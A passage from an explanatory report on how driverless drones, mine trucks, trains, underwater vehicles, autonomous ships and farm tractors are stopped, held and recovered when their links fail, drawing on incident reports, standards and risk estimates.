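DJI also argued that responsibility belongs to the pilot, that regulators had never required geofencing, and that it could not stop someone determined to get around it. But many people who fly where they shouldn't are not trying to get around it. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had improved safety, and warned that removing it would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. DJI replied that Europe had seen no increase in risk after a similar change, but The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over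 airports* noted that mandatory no-fly zones reportedly remained around British airports.

Critics of the change also pointed to a collision near Los Angeles. On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone struck a Super Scooper, an aircraft dropping water on the Palisades Fire with two crew on board. The drone's human pilot had launched it from the top of a car park to look at fire damage and lost sight of it after flying it at least 2.5 kilometres towards the fire, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The impact left a hole in the wing and put the aircraft out of service for at least three days, Epstein (2025) reported in *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced*.

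The collision shows how much damage a careless pilot can do, but DJI removed the geofences four days after the collision, so their removal did not cause it. It is also unclear whether a geofence would have helped. The Justice Department said flight restrictions around the fires were in force, but Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, wrote that the aircraft's path appeared to have stayed outside the restricted area.

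Later figures are also inconclusive. The US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at the two big Los Angeles fires, which began before the change (Avitt, 2026, *Busy airspace*). In 2026, there had been 67 incursions nationwide by late August (DroneXL, 2026), almost twice the 34 recorded away from the Los Angeles fires in all of 2025. More fires, more drones or better detection could also explain the rise.

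Replacing a limit with a warning makes sense only if someone is there to act on the warning. DJI's drones usually have a pilot, but a tractor that has lost its link has nobody to warn. Its boundary should stay in force until an authorised person lifts it, and the planning software should be unable to lift it. Emergency crews could receive authorisation in advance, and a person at the site could use a physical key if the link is down. The permission should cover one area and expire after a few hours, so that the old boundary returns even if no command arrives to restore it.

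## Stopping mine fleets and keeping them stopped

Unlike a tractor that reaches its boundary, which is usually alone in its field, driverless trucks in an open-pit mine may share the roads with each other and with human-driven water carts and light vehicles. One vehicle that stops transmitting can therefore bring several others to a halt. A stopped truck also has to stay stopped while somebody walks up to it, climbs aboard and takes over.

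ISO 17757 is the international standard for these machines. Its second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), replaced the first, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), in July 2019. ISO reviewed and confirmed the second edition in 2024, so it is still current. The 2019 edition added requirements on electromagnetic interference and more information on cybersecurity, and adapted the braking and steering tests to driverless operation, but left the stop requirements almost unchanged.

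Western Australia has its own code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), which lists ISO 17757 as still under development. New safety laws replaced the safety parts of the state's mining law on 31 March 2022, according to the department's *Minerals safety*. WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, says codes approved under the old law remain in effect under transitional arrangements, and it still publishes this one. A mine may use a different method if it is at least as safe, but the code can serve as evidence in court of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it.

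### All-stop and remote stop

ISO requires that every autonomous machine can be stopped from a safe distance. If people supervise the machines from a control room, they must also have an all-stop, a command that halts a group of autonomous machines at once. In the 2017 edition, the all-stop covered every machine in the autonomous zone, the part of the site where machines may drive themselves. ISO (2019) instead applies it to the machines that the operator supervises, so if two supervisors each watch 15 of a zone's 30 trucks, one supervisor's all-stop may leave the other 15 running. A mine that wants a single button to stop the whole pit should therefore specify that when it buys the system.

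If the risk assessment shows a need, the mine must add a separate remote stop, a portable device that halts all autonomous machines within a certain range or all those in the zone. A surveyor working on foot could carry one.

The device's range has to exceed the truck's stopping distance. Suppose a truck is travelling at 50 km/h, receives the command after 0.2 seconds, has a brake lag of one second and slows at 2 metres per second squared on level ground. It stops in about 65 metres on the flat and about 111 metres on a 10% downhill ramp. A device with a range of 100 metres would protect the surveyor on the flat, but on the ramp the truck might not stop in time.

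Both kinds of stop put the machine into what ISO calls a halted state, in which all motion has stopped and the machine can't move again until an operator acts. Suppliers should state the expected delay and the maximum delay before the brakes activate. The maximum can be much longer than the expected delay because an all-stop has to reach many trucks at once. If each of 30 trucks has a 2% chance of being in a radio gap at any moment, independently of the others, the chance that all of them receive the first transmission is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so at least one truck misses it about 45% of the time.

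A truck in a communications gap relies on a passive stop, which halts it only when a timer runs out, so the supervisor cannot assume that pressing the stop button immediately stops every truck in the pit. Under the Western Australian code, an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a comparable mine with drivers, even when communications fail, so the design needs the passive stop as much as the button.

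The code also requires mines to report any truck that fails to stop when the control room or its own onboard system commands it to, and any truck that starts moving without the all-clear. Mines need not report a truck that fails to start.

### Collisions between driverless trucks

In February 2019, two driverless trucks collided during a Wi-Fi outage at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. Fortescue said the collision happened at low speed, injured nobody and did not result from any failure of the autonomous system.

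Trucks can collide during a network outage even if each one works as designed. Suppose each truck learns the positions of the others over the network. An outage makes the truck in front stop and prevents the truck behind from finding out. If the truck behind has a timeout of 2 seconds, it continues at full speed for that long unless its own sensors detect the obstacle. Its following distance therefore has to cover how far it travels during the timeout as well as while braking. To find out whether an outage is safe, a mine has to test several trucks losing the network together, because testing them one at a time would not reveal this risk.

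At BHP's Jimblebar mine, two driverless trucks collided on a wet road. A stop command cannot give the tyres more grip, and losing some of it matters most on a slope. Take a truck at 40 km/h that can slow at 2 metres per second squared on a dry road and at half that rate on a wet one, ignoring the time before the brakes take hold:

| Road | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 31 m | 62 m |
| 10% downhill | 60 m | About 2.6 km |

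On the wet downhill road, gravity cancels nearly all of the braking, so in practice the truck slides until the slope ends or it hits something. An all-stop during a cloudburst could make matters worse if it makes every truck on a ramp brake hard at once. Slowing the trucks or clearing the ramps before the road gets slippery works better. The Western Australian code gives stopping work in bad weather as an example of a primary control, which avoids the risk instead of limiting its effects.

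A newer WorkSafe WA code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, updated in August 2026, also covers road surfaces and traffic rules. It deals with the design and maintenance of haul roads for mines in general. Good signs and markings matter too, as in the water cart collision described in WorkSafe WA's incident report 226.

### When another vehicle's silence stops a truck

A driverless truck may stop even though its own link is working. The mine's control system can project a safety zone around each vehicle it tracks, and trucks must not drive into another vehicle's zone. If a light vehicle travelling at 40 km/h stops reporting its position, it could be 111 metres from its last known position after ten seconds and 667 metres away after a minute. A cautiously designed system therefore keeps trucks well away from the vehicle until it reports again.

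In 2021 this protection led to a near miss at a Western Australian mine. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator at the time, gives the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the driverless trucks failed, which reduced the coverage.
2. Several vehicles lost communications. Two driverless trucks nearby still had theirs, but they stopped because of the safety zone that the system projected around the silent vehicles.
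3. Staff believed that the two trucks had lost communications themselves, and sent two operators to recover them by hand.
4. Staff also believed that none of the driverless trucks in the area could resume work, so they gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there.
5. As the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communications. The safety zone disappeared.
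6. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
7. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The cause was easy to mistake because a truck that has lost its link stands still, just like one waiting for a zone to clear, and the trailer failure seemed to explain the stop. But even if the trucks had lost their link, they would not have been safe to board. A technician repairing the trailer might have restored the link while the operators were on the ladders, and the trucks could then have moved unless they needed a new command to restart.

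DMIRS found that the trucks were in "exception mode", in which they are not safe to approach, when they should have been in a suspended mode. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. Staff were unsure what the trucks would do in each mode, and earlier communication faults may have made them less alert to the danger. Needless stops can therefore put people at risk as well as reduce production, because each one may send people out to a truck, and after enough harmless recoveries they may stop expecting it to move.

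Staff could also override functions that the system's designers intended as critical safety controls. Removing a vehicle from the system probably seemed like tidying up after a fault, but the vehicle's presence there was the only thing still keeping the trucks in place. A better interface would have listed the trucks that the deactivation would release, and blocked it while anyone was on foot beside them. DMIRS told mines to assess the risks before letting people override safety controls manually.

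### Stationary, halted and locked out

The two trucks at the mine were stationary, but nobody had locked them out. Their control system was waiting for a condition to change and could then drive them on without another human command. To lock a machine out, a worker switches off its source of power or motion at an isolator, fits a personal padlock that holds the isolator in the off position, and keeps the key. A change on a screen elsewhere or a returning radio signal then cannot start the machine.

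A machine in ISO's halted state, unlike one that is only standing still, needs an operator's action to resume. This is not a lockout, because the operator may be in a control room many kilometres away, unaware that somebody is under the truck. The standard therefore has a separate approach mode, in which the machine will not move unless someone on board acts.

| Condition | What can set the truck moving | Can a person approach? |
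|---|---|---|
| Waiting, as in exception mode | The obstruction clears, with no new human command | No |
| Halted | An operator's command, perhaps from far away | Not on this basis alone |
| Approach mode | Someone on board | Yes, following the site's procedure |
| Locked out | Nobody, until the person who fitted the lock removes it and someone restarts the truck | Yes, including for repairs that the lockout covers |

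A mine could remove the first row by requiring a human command after every stop. But if 30 trucks each give way to other vehicles ten times an hour, a supervisor would have to release a truck every 12 seconds on average. The supervisor would soon approve releases without checking, so the extra step would protect nobody.

A compromise is to let a truck restart by itself after a brief pause for traffic, but require a release once it has stood still for several minutes or the network has reported a fault. If the trucks in the 2021 incident had worked this way, they would probably have stayed stopped, because the network fault had already occurred when the operators set out. Each truck should be released separately, after a check that nobody is near it.

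The mode has to be visible from the ground. ISO recommends a flashing blue light for a machine that is driving itself and a flashing green one for manual mode, and it requires a separate indication of approach mode. Without the green light, a truck with a broken blue lamp would look the same as one in manual mode. A worker who sees no light should assume that the truck can move.

Horn signals are a weak last defence. The two blasts in 2021 gave the operators enough warning to react, but someone changing a hose underneath a truck might not have got out in time. DMIRS also noted that the trucks had not detected the people about to board. Sensors designed to detect obstacles in the road may not cover the ladder.

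### The train whose brakes released after an hour

On 5 November 2018 a loaded BHP ore train stopped safely on a slope in Western Australia, then rolled away an hour later with nobody on board. The train was not autonomous. Its driver had climbed down to apply the handbrakes, and the state's code for autonomous mining does not cover trains. But the train had made a kind of passive stop with a time limit.

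The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) gives the full account. The train had 268 ore cars and four locomotives, was almost 2.9 kilometres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. At about 3:38 am, as it travelled downhill, a connector in the electrical cable between two cars came apart. The brakes came on automatically, and by about 3:40 the train had stopped on a 1.5% slope. Gravity pulled it down the slope with a force equal to the weight of about 640 tonnes.

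The train had two braking systems. The older one used a pipe full of compressed air running the length of the train. Lowering the pressure applied the brakes on every car. BHP had added a newer system, which sent electrical commands through the cable to a control device on each car. It braked all the cars at once while the air pipe stayed full.

When the cable broke, the devices beyond that point applied their brakes and kept running on battery power. They followed an American railway standard, under which a device shuts down one hour after it loses both its power supply and the signal from the lead locomotive. The shutdown saves the battery when, for example, a car is parked. As a device shuts down, it releases the electronic brake and leaves the braking to the air system. The air system was not applying any brakes because the pipe was still full of air.

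Before leaving the cab, the driver could have prevented this by moving the brake handle to its emergency position, which would have emptied the air pipe. BHP's procedure included this step but relied heavily on drivers' memories, and the company had not clearly explained why the step mattered. The driver knew that the electronic emergency brake was on and had also applied the locomotive brakes, so the train appeared secure.

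At about 3:53 the driver set out in the dark to apply handbrakes, climbing up and down the steep stone ballast beside each car. The train controller had calculated that all the cars needed them. When the brakes released at 4:38, the driver had applied handbrakes on 104 to 114 of the 134 cars in the first group. At that pace, one person would need nearly two hours for the whole train.

A maintenance crew had arrived to help at about 4:22, with instructions to start from the rear, but they mistakenly applied handbrakes to an empty train on the next track. Even on the right train, they would have had at most 16 minutes, enough at the driver's pace for about 40 more cars, well short of the total. With more people, the work might have gone faster, but nothing in the plan ensured that the handbrakes would be on before the other brakes came off.

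### Why the protection system could not stop the train

The lead locomotive had an automatic protection system designed to stop a runaway train. It would request braking if the train moved more than half a metre with the controls in neutral. The system detected the movement and requested braking, then did so again when the train passed a red signal and when it exceeded the speed limit, but none of the requests had any effect.

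The protection system could not empty the air pipe itself. It sent requests to the locomotive's brake controller, whose response depended on the braking system in use. In conventional mode, the controller would have let the air out of the pipe and applied the brakes on every car, but in electronic mode it sent an electrical command along the cable. The lead locomotives and the few cars in front of the break received the command, but their brakes were already fully on. Most of the train was beyond the break, with its control devices switched off.

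So the backup relied on the same cable whose failure had stopped the train. The train's vigilance device could not help either, because it switches itself off when the driver applies the locomotive brakes or puts the controls in neutral, and the driver had done both before getting down.

The driver slipped on the ballast as the train started to move. The fall knocked the radio off its channel, so the driver could not report the runaway until 4:46. The controllers told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to a safe place. The runaway reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains were limited to 60 km/h. At about 5:26, after it had travelled 91 kilometres, the controllers derailed it by switching it from one track to the other at 144 km/h. The crash destroyed 245 cars, two locomotives and about 2 kilometres of track, but nobody was hurt.

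BHP later developed software that gives the protection system access to every braking mode on the train, so that the system can brake a runaway train effectively. In its safety issue record, the ATSB judged that this had reduced the risk. Until all the locomotives had the software, drivers had to fill in a form after an emergency stop and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab.

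The same check applies to a haul truck or any other machine that has to wait for people to reach it. Its designers should add up the time needed to notice the stop, travel to the machine and secure it, and compare the total with how long the machine can hold itself. If it takes 20 minutes to notice, 40 to travel and 30 to secure, a one-hour hold is half an hour too short. A two-hour hold would cover that case but fail if a flood closed the road. A hold that lasts until somebody releases it is better.

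### Recovering a stopped truck

Suppose the driverless truck from the ramp has lost its link and driven to its bay. Its controllers want to bring it back without anyone climbing aboard. DMIRS suggests that mines consider driving such trucks remotely or having them follow another vehicle. Either method may need the communications that have just failed, so the mine still needs a boarding procedure. In this case, a mechanic goes out to the truck.

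The mechanic first checks the truck's number to make sure it is the right one, then confirms its mode. The control room's screen may show a mode that the truck reported before the link failed, so the mechanic also reads the light on the truck from a safe distance. If it is flashing blue, or if there is no light, the mechanic stays back and uses the remote stop. The truck then has to go into approach mode. The control room may be unable to send that command, so the designers should provide a local way to give it, such as short-range radio from the mechanic's transmitter.

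The truck then needs to be held in place without power. In the bay, this could be done with a spring-applied parking brake, with the wheels resting against a bank of earth or in a shallow ditch in case the brake fails. The mechanic can check the wheels from a distance, but the brake is harder to check, so its indicator should show that the brake has engaged, not merely that the computer has commanded it to. For a train, the equivalent is to empty the air pipe and then apply handbrakes, because air can leak out of the cars' brakes over time.

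Lockout begins before the mechanic approaches the truck. The control room withdraws the truck's permission to drive and records that the mechanic is working on it. No other change in the system, such as removing another vehicle or its safety zone, should be able to cancel this block. If the permission to drive was granted as a lease, the control room also waits for the lease to expire.

The mechanic can now approach, staying out of the truck's path and going first to an isolator within reach from the ground. The mechanic switches it off, fits the padlock, tries to start the truck to prove that it cannot move, and only then climbs up or reaches underneath. A second worker adds another padlock, so that neither can restart the truck while the other is still there. After a fire or injury, under the Western Australian code, someone from the autonomous mining team should brief the rescuers before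 they enter the area, and may have to escort them.

To restart the truck, the workers move clear, and each removes their own padlock. Someone who can see the surroundings checks that nobody else is near. A camera that shows only the road ahead is not enough, because the code lists restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it as a risk. By this point, the truck should have discarded its old command. It sounds its horn and moves only after an operator deliberately gives it a new command.

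## Recalling vehicles under water

Operators usually need a vehicle hundreds of metres below the surface to come up by itself, because nobody can reach it to lock it out, as a mechanic can with a stopped truck. They have to use sound to tell it from a distance to surface.

### Why commands travel as sound

Radio waves drive electric currents in salt water, and the currents turn the wave's energy into heat. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 37% of its starting value. In seawater it is roughly:

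δ = 250/√f

Here δ is the skin depth in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz, far below the frequencies of Wi-Fi, the skin depth is 0.25 metres, so 5 metres of water cut the amplitude to about two billionths of its original value. At 10 kilohertz, the skin depth is 2.5 metres. Navies use frequencies in that range to reach submarines near the surface, but transmitting requires enormous antennas on land, so a small AUV could receive signals but not reply.

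Sound can travel kilometres through water, at about 1,500 metres per second. A command to an AUV 6 kilometres away takes 4 seconds to arrive, and the confirmation takes another 4. An AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 12 metres in those 8 seconds, which seldom matters in open water. But the standard for radio stops allows a delay of at most half a second, and an acoustic command cannot reach a vehicle more than 750 metres away in that time.

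Acoustic modems typically carry from tens to a few thousand bits per second. At 100 bits per second, a 200-bit command takes 2 seconds to send, and a one-megabyte photograph would take 22 hours. The supervisor therefore works from a few numbers, such as depth, position and battery charge. Contact is also intermittent because layers of warmer and colder water bend sound away from the receiver, echoes from the surface and seabed blur the signal, and the ship's propellers can drown out a faint reply.

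### What an acoustic command can do

Operators usually use a short list of coded commands: abort the mission and surface, drop a weight, hold position, go to another waypoint, or start a different stored mission. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) lists the faults of the British vehicle Autosub3, several of which show why a ship needs such commands. On one mission, the vehicle failed to home on its beacon and headed in an uncontrolled direction until the operators stopped it acoustically. On another, it switched into homing mode just before a dive and set off north. It should have left that mode after two minutes, but a configuration error would have kept it on its last heading indefinitely. The ship had to chase the vehicle to get the stop command through. The ship's acoustic equipment happened to be set up in a way that let it steam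 at 9 knots instead of 6.

A command can also rescue a vehicle that has already stopped. In 1996 the Canadian AUV Theseus was returning from a 175-kilometre run under Arctic ice when it failed to home on one of its beacons. Its fault control parked it under the ice, and operators then sent it instructions by telemetry, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2016).

A reply from the vehicle's modem shows only that the command arrived. To find out whether the vehicle is obeying, the ship can time an acoustic signal to the vehicle's transponder and back. The round trip takes 4 seconds if the vehicle is 3,000 metres directly below, and 3.92 seconds after it has risen for a minute at 1 metre per second. If the ship is well off to one side, the change is smaller and harder to interpret, so it helps if the vehicle includes its measured depth in each reply.

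Some replies contain too little information to act on. *Ocean Planet Exploration Recovery of NIPR AUV MONACA* (2026) recounts that the Japanese team searching for MONACA picked up two weak responses that contained neither depth nor direction, when the vehicle had perhaps one or two hours of battery left. A vehicle that never replies may still be working properly. Autosub3 once completed a 204-kilometre mission during which its acoustic telemetry gave no replies.

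### The layers of an abort system

Because a command may not reach the vehicle, designers give it several other ways to end its mission. The table shows example settings for a hypothetical 20-hour survey in open water.

| Layer | Example setting | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Abort if the depth controller is silent for 60 seconds | Working computer and wiring |
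| Depth and altitude limits | Abort below 1,200 metres or within 10 metres of the seabed | Pressure sensor, sonar and computer |
| Mission timer | Abort after 22 hours | A clock and a way to release the weight |
| Drop weight on an electromagnet | Falls when the current stops | Gravity |
| Corrodible link | Parts after about 28 hours | Seawater |
| Beacons | Transmit after an abort | Their own battery |

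The upper layers can catch problems early. Autosub3 once aborted at a depth of 50 metres because nobody had given it a depth to keep. On another dive, it aborted after four minutes when its internal network failed.

The drop weight works like the spring-applied brake on a truck. An electromagnet holds it against the vehicle, and any layer can release it by cutting the current. A dead battery also cuts the current, so the weight falls even if every computer on board has failed. However, the magnet drains the battery for as long as it holds the weight.

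The corrodible link is a backup in case the weight jams or the magnet stays on. It is a piece of metal that holds a second weight and dissolves in seawater at a roughly known rate, so it acts as a timer with no electronics. The timing is imprecise, and cold water slows the corrosion. If a link can break up to 20% earlier or later than rated, a 28-hour link can break after 22.4 to 33.6 hours. A 24-hour link could break after 19.2 hours and end the survey early. Some vehicles instead pass a current through the link to corrode it within minutes on command.

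Dropping a weight helps only if the vehicle can still float. Engineers usually trim an AUV to be slightly buoyant, so that it drifts upwards when its propeller stops, and dropping the weight adds to that lift. Releasing a 20-kilogram steel weight adds about 17 kilograms of lift, because the water was already supporting the rest. A leak that lets in about 17 litres of seawater cancels the gain.

Each layer can also trigger at the wrong time. Before one mission, the Autosub3 team could not load the abort weight properly because the keeper that secures it had become distorted. If the team had missed this, the weight could have dropped out during the dive. That would have wasted a day in open water, but under an ice shelf the team could have lost the vehicle.

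The vehicle's beacons need to work both under water and at the surface, because it may end up in either place. An acoustic pinger works under water, while a satellite transmitter and a flashing light work only at the surface. A vehicle rising 3,000 metres at 0.5 metres per second takes 100 minutes to surface, and a current of 0.25 metres per second carries it 1.5 kilometres in that time. A vehicle may also fail to rise. A faulty navigation sensor once sent Autosub3 into the bed of the Celtic Sea, where it became entangled in a discarded fishing net. Its emergency beacon gave an estimated position, and another ship recovered it a few weeks later, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*.

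### When floating up is the wrong response

At the surface a vehicle can get a satellite fix, report its position by radio and wait without using its motors, which is why surfacing is the usual safe state. How safe it is depends on what is up there. Griffiths and Trembanis illustrate this with a software bug that struck an earlier vehicle, Autosub1, in the North Sea in 1999. Seven hours after launch it got stuck at its correct depth, circling in an oval of 125 by 75 metres. The crew found it easily by listening for its pinger. In their worked example, an expert judges how likely the same bug would be to cause a loss elsewhere:

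| Environment | Chance of loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% | A beacon, the emergency release or the satellite transmitter would have to fail too |
| Coast | 0.3% | Extra time at the surface exposes the vehicle to more hazards |
| Sea ice | 10% | Rescue is very possible but not certain |
| Ice shelf | 70% | Certain loss if the bug appears, but a short mission may end first |

Near the coast, the main danger at the surface is traffic. The vehicle's own ship is also a hazard, because an AUV that comes up underneath it can hit the hull or propellers. The crew should know roughly where the AUV will surface and move the ship clear before they send the command.

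Sea ice may have gaps, and an icebreaker can make more. An ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, is typically 180 metres thick even at its seaward end. Griffiths and Trembanis think a tethered robot might retrieve a vehicle stranded a few hundred metres in from the edge. Further in, a team that knew the vehicle's position accurately could drill down to it with hot water, but this would be very expensive.

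Under ice, a better fallback is often to turn round and follow the outward route back to open water, or to park as Theseus did and wait for instructions. Both need power and a working computer. Parking also uses up time, and a vehicle resting against sea ice that drifts at 0.1 metres per second would be 8.6 kilometres away after a day. Designers can block the routine aborts while the vehicle is under ice, but they have to decide whether a dead battery should still release the weight. Releasing it pins the vehicle against the ice, where drillers might reach it, whereas a vehicle that sinks may be beyond reach.

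### How Argo floats avoid ice

Argo floats have no propeller or pilot, and change depth by pumping oil into or out of an external bladder. Several thousand drift through the oceans. About every ten days, each one rises from around 2,000 metres, measures temperature and salinity on the way up, and sends the results by satellite. In polar winter, a float could rise into the ice and break its antenna.

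A float can't see the ice, but it can measure the water beneath it. Seawater of typical Antarctic salinity freezes at about −1.87 °C, and the water just under winter ice stays close to that temperature. After the ice melts, sunlight warms the upper layer. A rule that researchers developed for the Weddell Sea works as follows:

1. As the float rises, it records the temperature between depths of about 50 and 20 metres.
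2. It takes the median of those readings.
3. If the median is below −1.79 °C, it assumes that there is ice overhead, stores its data and sinks again.
4. Otherwise, it continues to the surface and transmits, including any data stored from earlier cycles.

A float that wrongly detects ice delivers its data late, while one that fails to detect ice may be crushed. Raising the threshold makes missed ice rarer but false detections more common, and the best setting differs between regions. The rule also delays new instructions. A float that stays down for eight months stores about 24 profiles, and scientists cannot change its schedule until it next reaches the surface.

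### Autosub2, Nereus and Ran

Autosub2 disappeared on 16 February 2005, on its second mission under an ice shelf. It was beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the edge of the Fimbulisen. The team pinpointed the vehicle from its beacon but had no way to recover it, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*.

In a press account that May, *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, Fazackerley (2005) described the robot getting into trouble and trying to float up. The inquiry could not confirm this and considered an abort and a loss of power equally likely. If the vehicle did abort, a function meant to save it left it trapped. The *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* put the chance that the original fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25% and in design at 14%. It urged particular attention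 to electrical connectors and wiring. Faults in Autosub3 soon gave that advice some support. In July 2005 a network failure made it abort a 1.5-kilometre trial, and tests much later found badly crimped joints in its wiring.

The American vehicle Nereus could work by itself or be controlled through a thin optical fibre. In May 2014 it was 9,990 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, off New Zealand, and had just lifted off the seafloor when its team lost all contact with it. Marine Technology News' *Deep Sea UV Implodes in Kermadec Trench* (2014) reported that the team was not particularly worried at first. It had lost contact before, and the designers had programmed Nereus to wait when that happened.

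According to a timeline from UNOLS, an organisation of American oceanographic laboratories, the crew sent abort codes many times, changed the ship's heading and stopped its propellers, but heard nothing from the vehicle. Almost 13 hours after losing contact, they saw debris on the surface. At about the time contact ceased, a team member below decks had heard two loud, echoing sounds followed by a series like popcorn, which made sense only after the debris appeared. *R.I.P. Nereus* (Pratt, 2014) reported that the debris pointed to an implosion, probably of one or more of the ceramic spheres that kept the vehicle afloat. It remained unclear why a sphere would have failed on that dive. An abort code could not have helped by then, because the vehicle was no longer intact to receive it.

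Ran left even less evidence when it disappeared under the Dotson Ice Shelf in early 2024, and nobody knows whether it hit something, lost power or lost its way. It was on the last planned dive of the expedition, after several successful dives under the neighbouring Thwaites ice. In 2022 it had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in 27 days under the Dotson shelf, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

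Its earlier success was weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the risk per kilometre is constant, 1,000 kilometres without a loss is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to three losses per 1,000 kilometres. At three losses per 1,000 kilometres, a 100-kilometre mission would have a 26% chance of ending in a loss.

### Estimating the chance of loss

The inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 criticised the lack of formal risk assessment. Before the vehicle's successor went under the ice, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, set out to estimate how likely it was to return. They had a record of 63 faults on 28 missions, plus ten missions without a fault. None of the faults had destroyed the vehicle, but most had happened in open water, where a crew can recover from almost any fault. The team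 therefore asked ten experts how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss in each of four environments, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The team averaged the answers, weighting each by confidence. For the homing failure that operators had ended with an acoustic command, the average chance of loss was 2% in open water, 5% near the coast, 15% under sea ice and 48% under an ice shelf. Individual estimates for the ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%.

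The next step turns these judgements into a chance of surviving to a given distance. In simplified form:

S(r) = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × …

S(r), the chance of surviving to distance r, is the product of the factors 1 − p/n for each fault that occurred before that distance. Here p is the pooled chance that the fault causes a loss, and n is the number of missions that got at least as far as the fault. If 20 missions were still running when a fault with p = 0.48 occurred, its factor is 0.976. A later fault with p = 0.2 and 10 missions still running has a factor of 0.98, so the chance of surviving both is 0.956.

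For a campaign under Pine Island Glacier in 2009, the estimated chance of losing Autosub3 was 10% for the minimum set of missions and 20% for the full set. With 30 kilometres of sea ice in front of the glacier, the estimates rose to 17% and 23%. The vehicle's owner accepted all four levels of risk.

These figures assumed the team would run the vehicle for 28 to 48 kilometres before every mission, in a place where they could still recover it. This trial run helps when faults tend to appear early. Suppose a vehicle has a 92% chance of surviving 30 kilometres, 90% of surviving 60 and 87% of surviving 90. If it goes straight under the ice for 60 kilometres, it has a 10% chance of being lost. If it has already completed 30 kilometres safely, its chance of being lost over the next 60 is 1 − 0.87/0.92, or about 5%.

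These estimates are less precise than they look. In open water, the worst-rated fault got an 11% chance of loss, but two of the eight experts who assessed it accounted for about 93% of that figure. The estimates also depend on the averaging method. A logarithmic average would have halved the ice-shelf estimate for the homing failure, from 48% to 24%. The team rejected this method because a single expert's answer of zero makes the whole average zero, which happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water. Neither method can account for a kind of fault that has not yet occurred. Autosub3 survived the campaign, but survival was likely whether the true risk was 5% or 25%.

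The estimates are more useful for comparing plans. They show how much risk a belt of sea ice adds, and whether a longer trial run is worth the ship time. A later version, *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss During their Missions*, separates the environment's effect on the vehicle from its effect on the support ship, because the same fault is less serious if the ship can reach the vehicle.

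### Autonomous ships that lose contact

A cargo ship on the surface can use radio and satellites, but it has no fallback equivalent to an underwater vehicle floating to the surface. At 15 knots, it travels 4.6 kilometres during a ten-minute loss of contact. If it stops its engines, it may drift aground or into the path of other ships.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code, which does not cover AUVs, took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 that would take effect on 1 January 2032.

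Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a single failure should not reduce the link's capacity. The operator should monitor the link, and the ship should enter a predefined fallback state when necessary. Designers must be able to test the fallback, which should protect people, other ships and the marine environment until normal operation resumes. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. During a fallback, crew or remote operators should be able to use the anchor, or the ship should be able to drop it by itself.

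The code's provisions on attacks are firmer. If a ship loses communication after a security incident, it should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until secure communication and control return. If intruders compromise the control centre ashore, a separate mechanism should cut the centre's connection. Even if the link is restored, the ship should not accept commands from the centre until someone has verified that the centre is secure.

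The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. A human master must remain responsible for the ship and be able to intervene when necessary, but may be ashore. While the link is down, a master ashore has to rely on the fallback. The code sets no maximum time without contact and does not specify whether the ship should anchor, hold its position or continue to a safer place. The designers have to propose an answer for each stage of the voyage, and the ship's flag state has to approve it.

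## Supervising driverless machines on farms

A driverless tractor that loses contact has an easier fallback than a cargo ship. It can usually stop where it is without blocking anyone, and somebody can drive out to it. But a field is harder to close off than a mine, so a walker or a child may be standing in the crop. The supervisor is often busy with other work, and if the tractor keeps stopping at planting time, the farmer can lose part of the harvest.

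### Watching from a phone or an office

John Deere sells tractors that can till a field without a driver. The farmer drives into a field already on the system's map, sets up the tillage tool, climbs down and leaves. A company manager told AgriNews (2025) that the farmer can then follow the work on a phone and change the speed or the tool's settings. John Deere says the tractor sends an alert if it senses an obstacle or a mechanical problem, and the farmer can look at live video. No remote driver is on standby to take over. Jahmy Hindman, Deere's chief technology officer, said in Mobility Engineering's *CES 2025* that people interact with the tractor through a mobile device.

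Carbon Robotics, which fits its own equipment to Deere tractors, employs the supervisors itself. Its trained staff in Richland, Washington, can monitor and take control of tractors anywhere in the world, according to GeekWire's *Carbon Robotics unveils AutoTractor*. Via Satellite (2025) reported that the cameras and safety sensors send their data over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. When a coyote or an irrigation pipe makes a tractor stop, the remote team handles the problem while the farmer carries on with other work.

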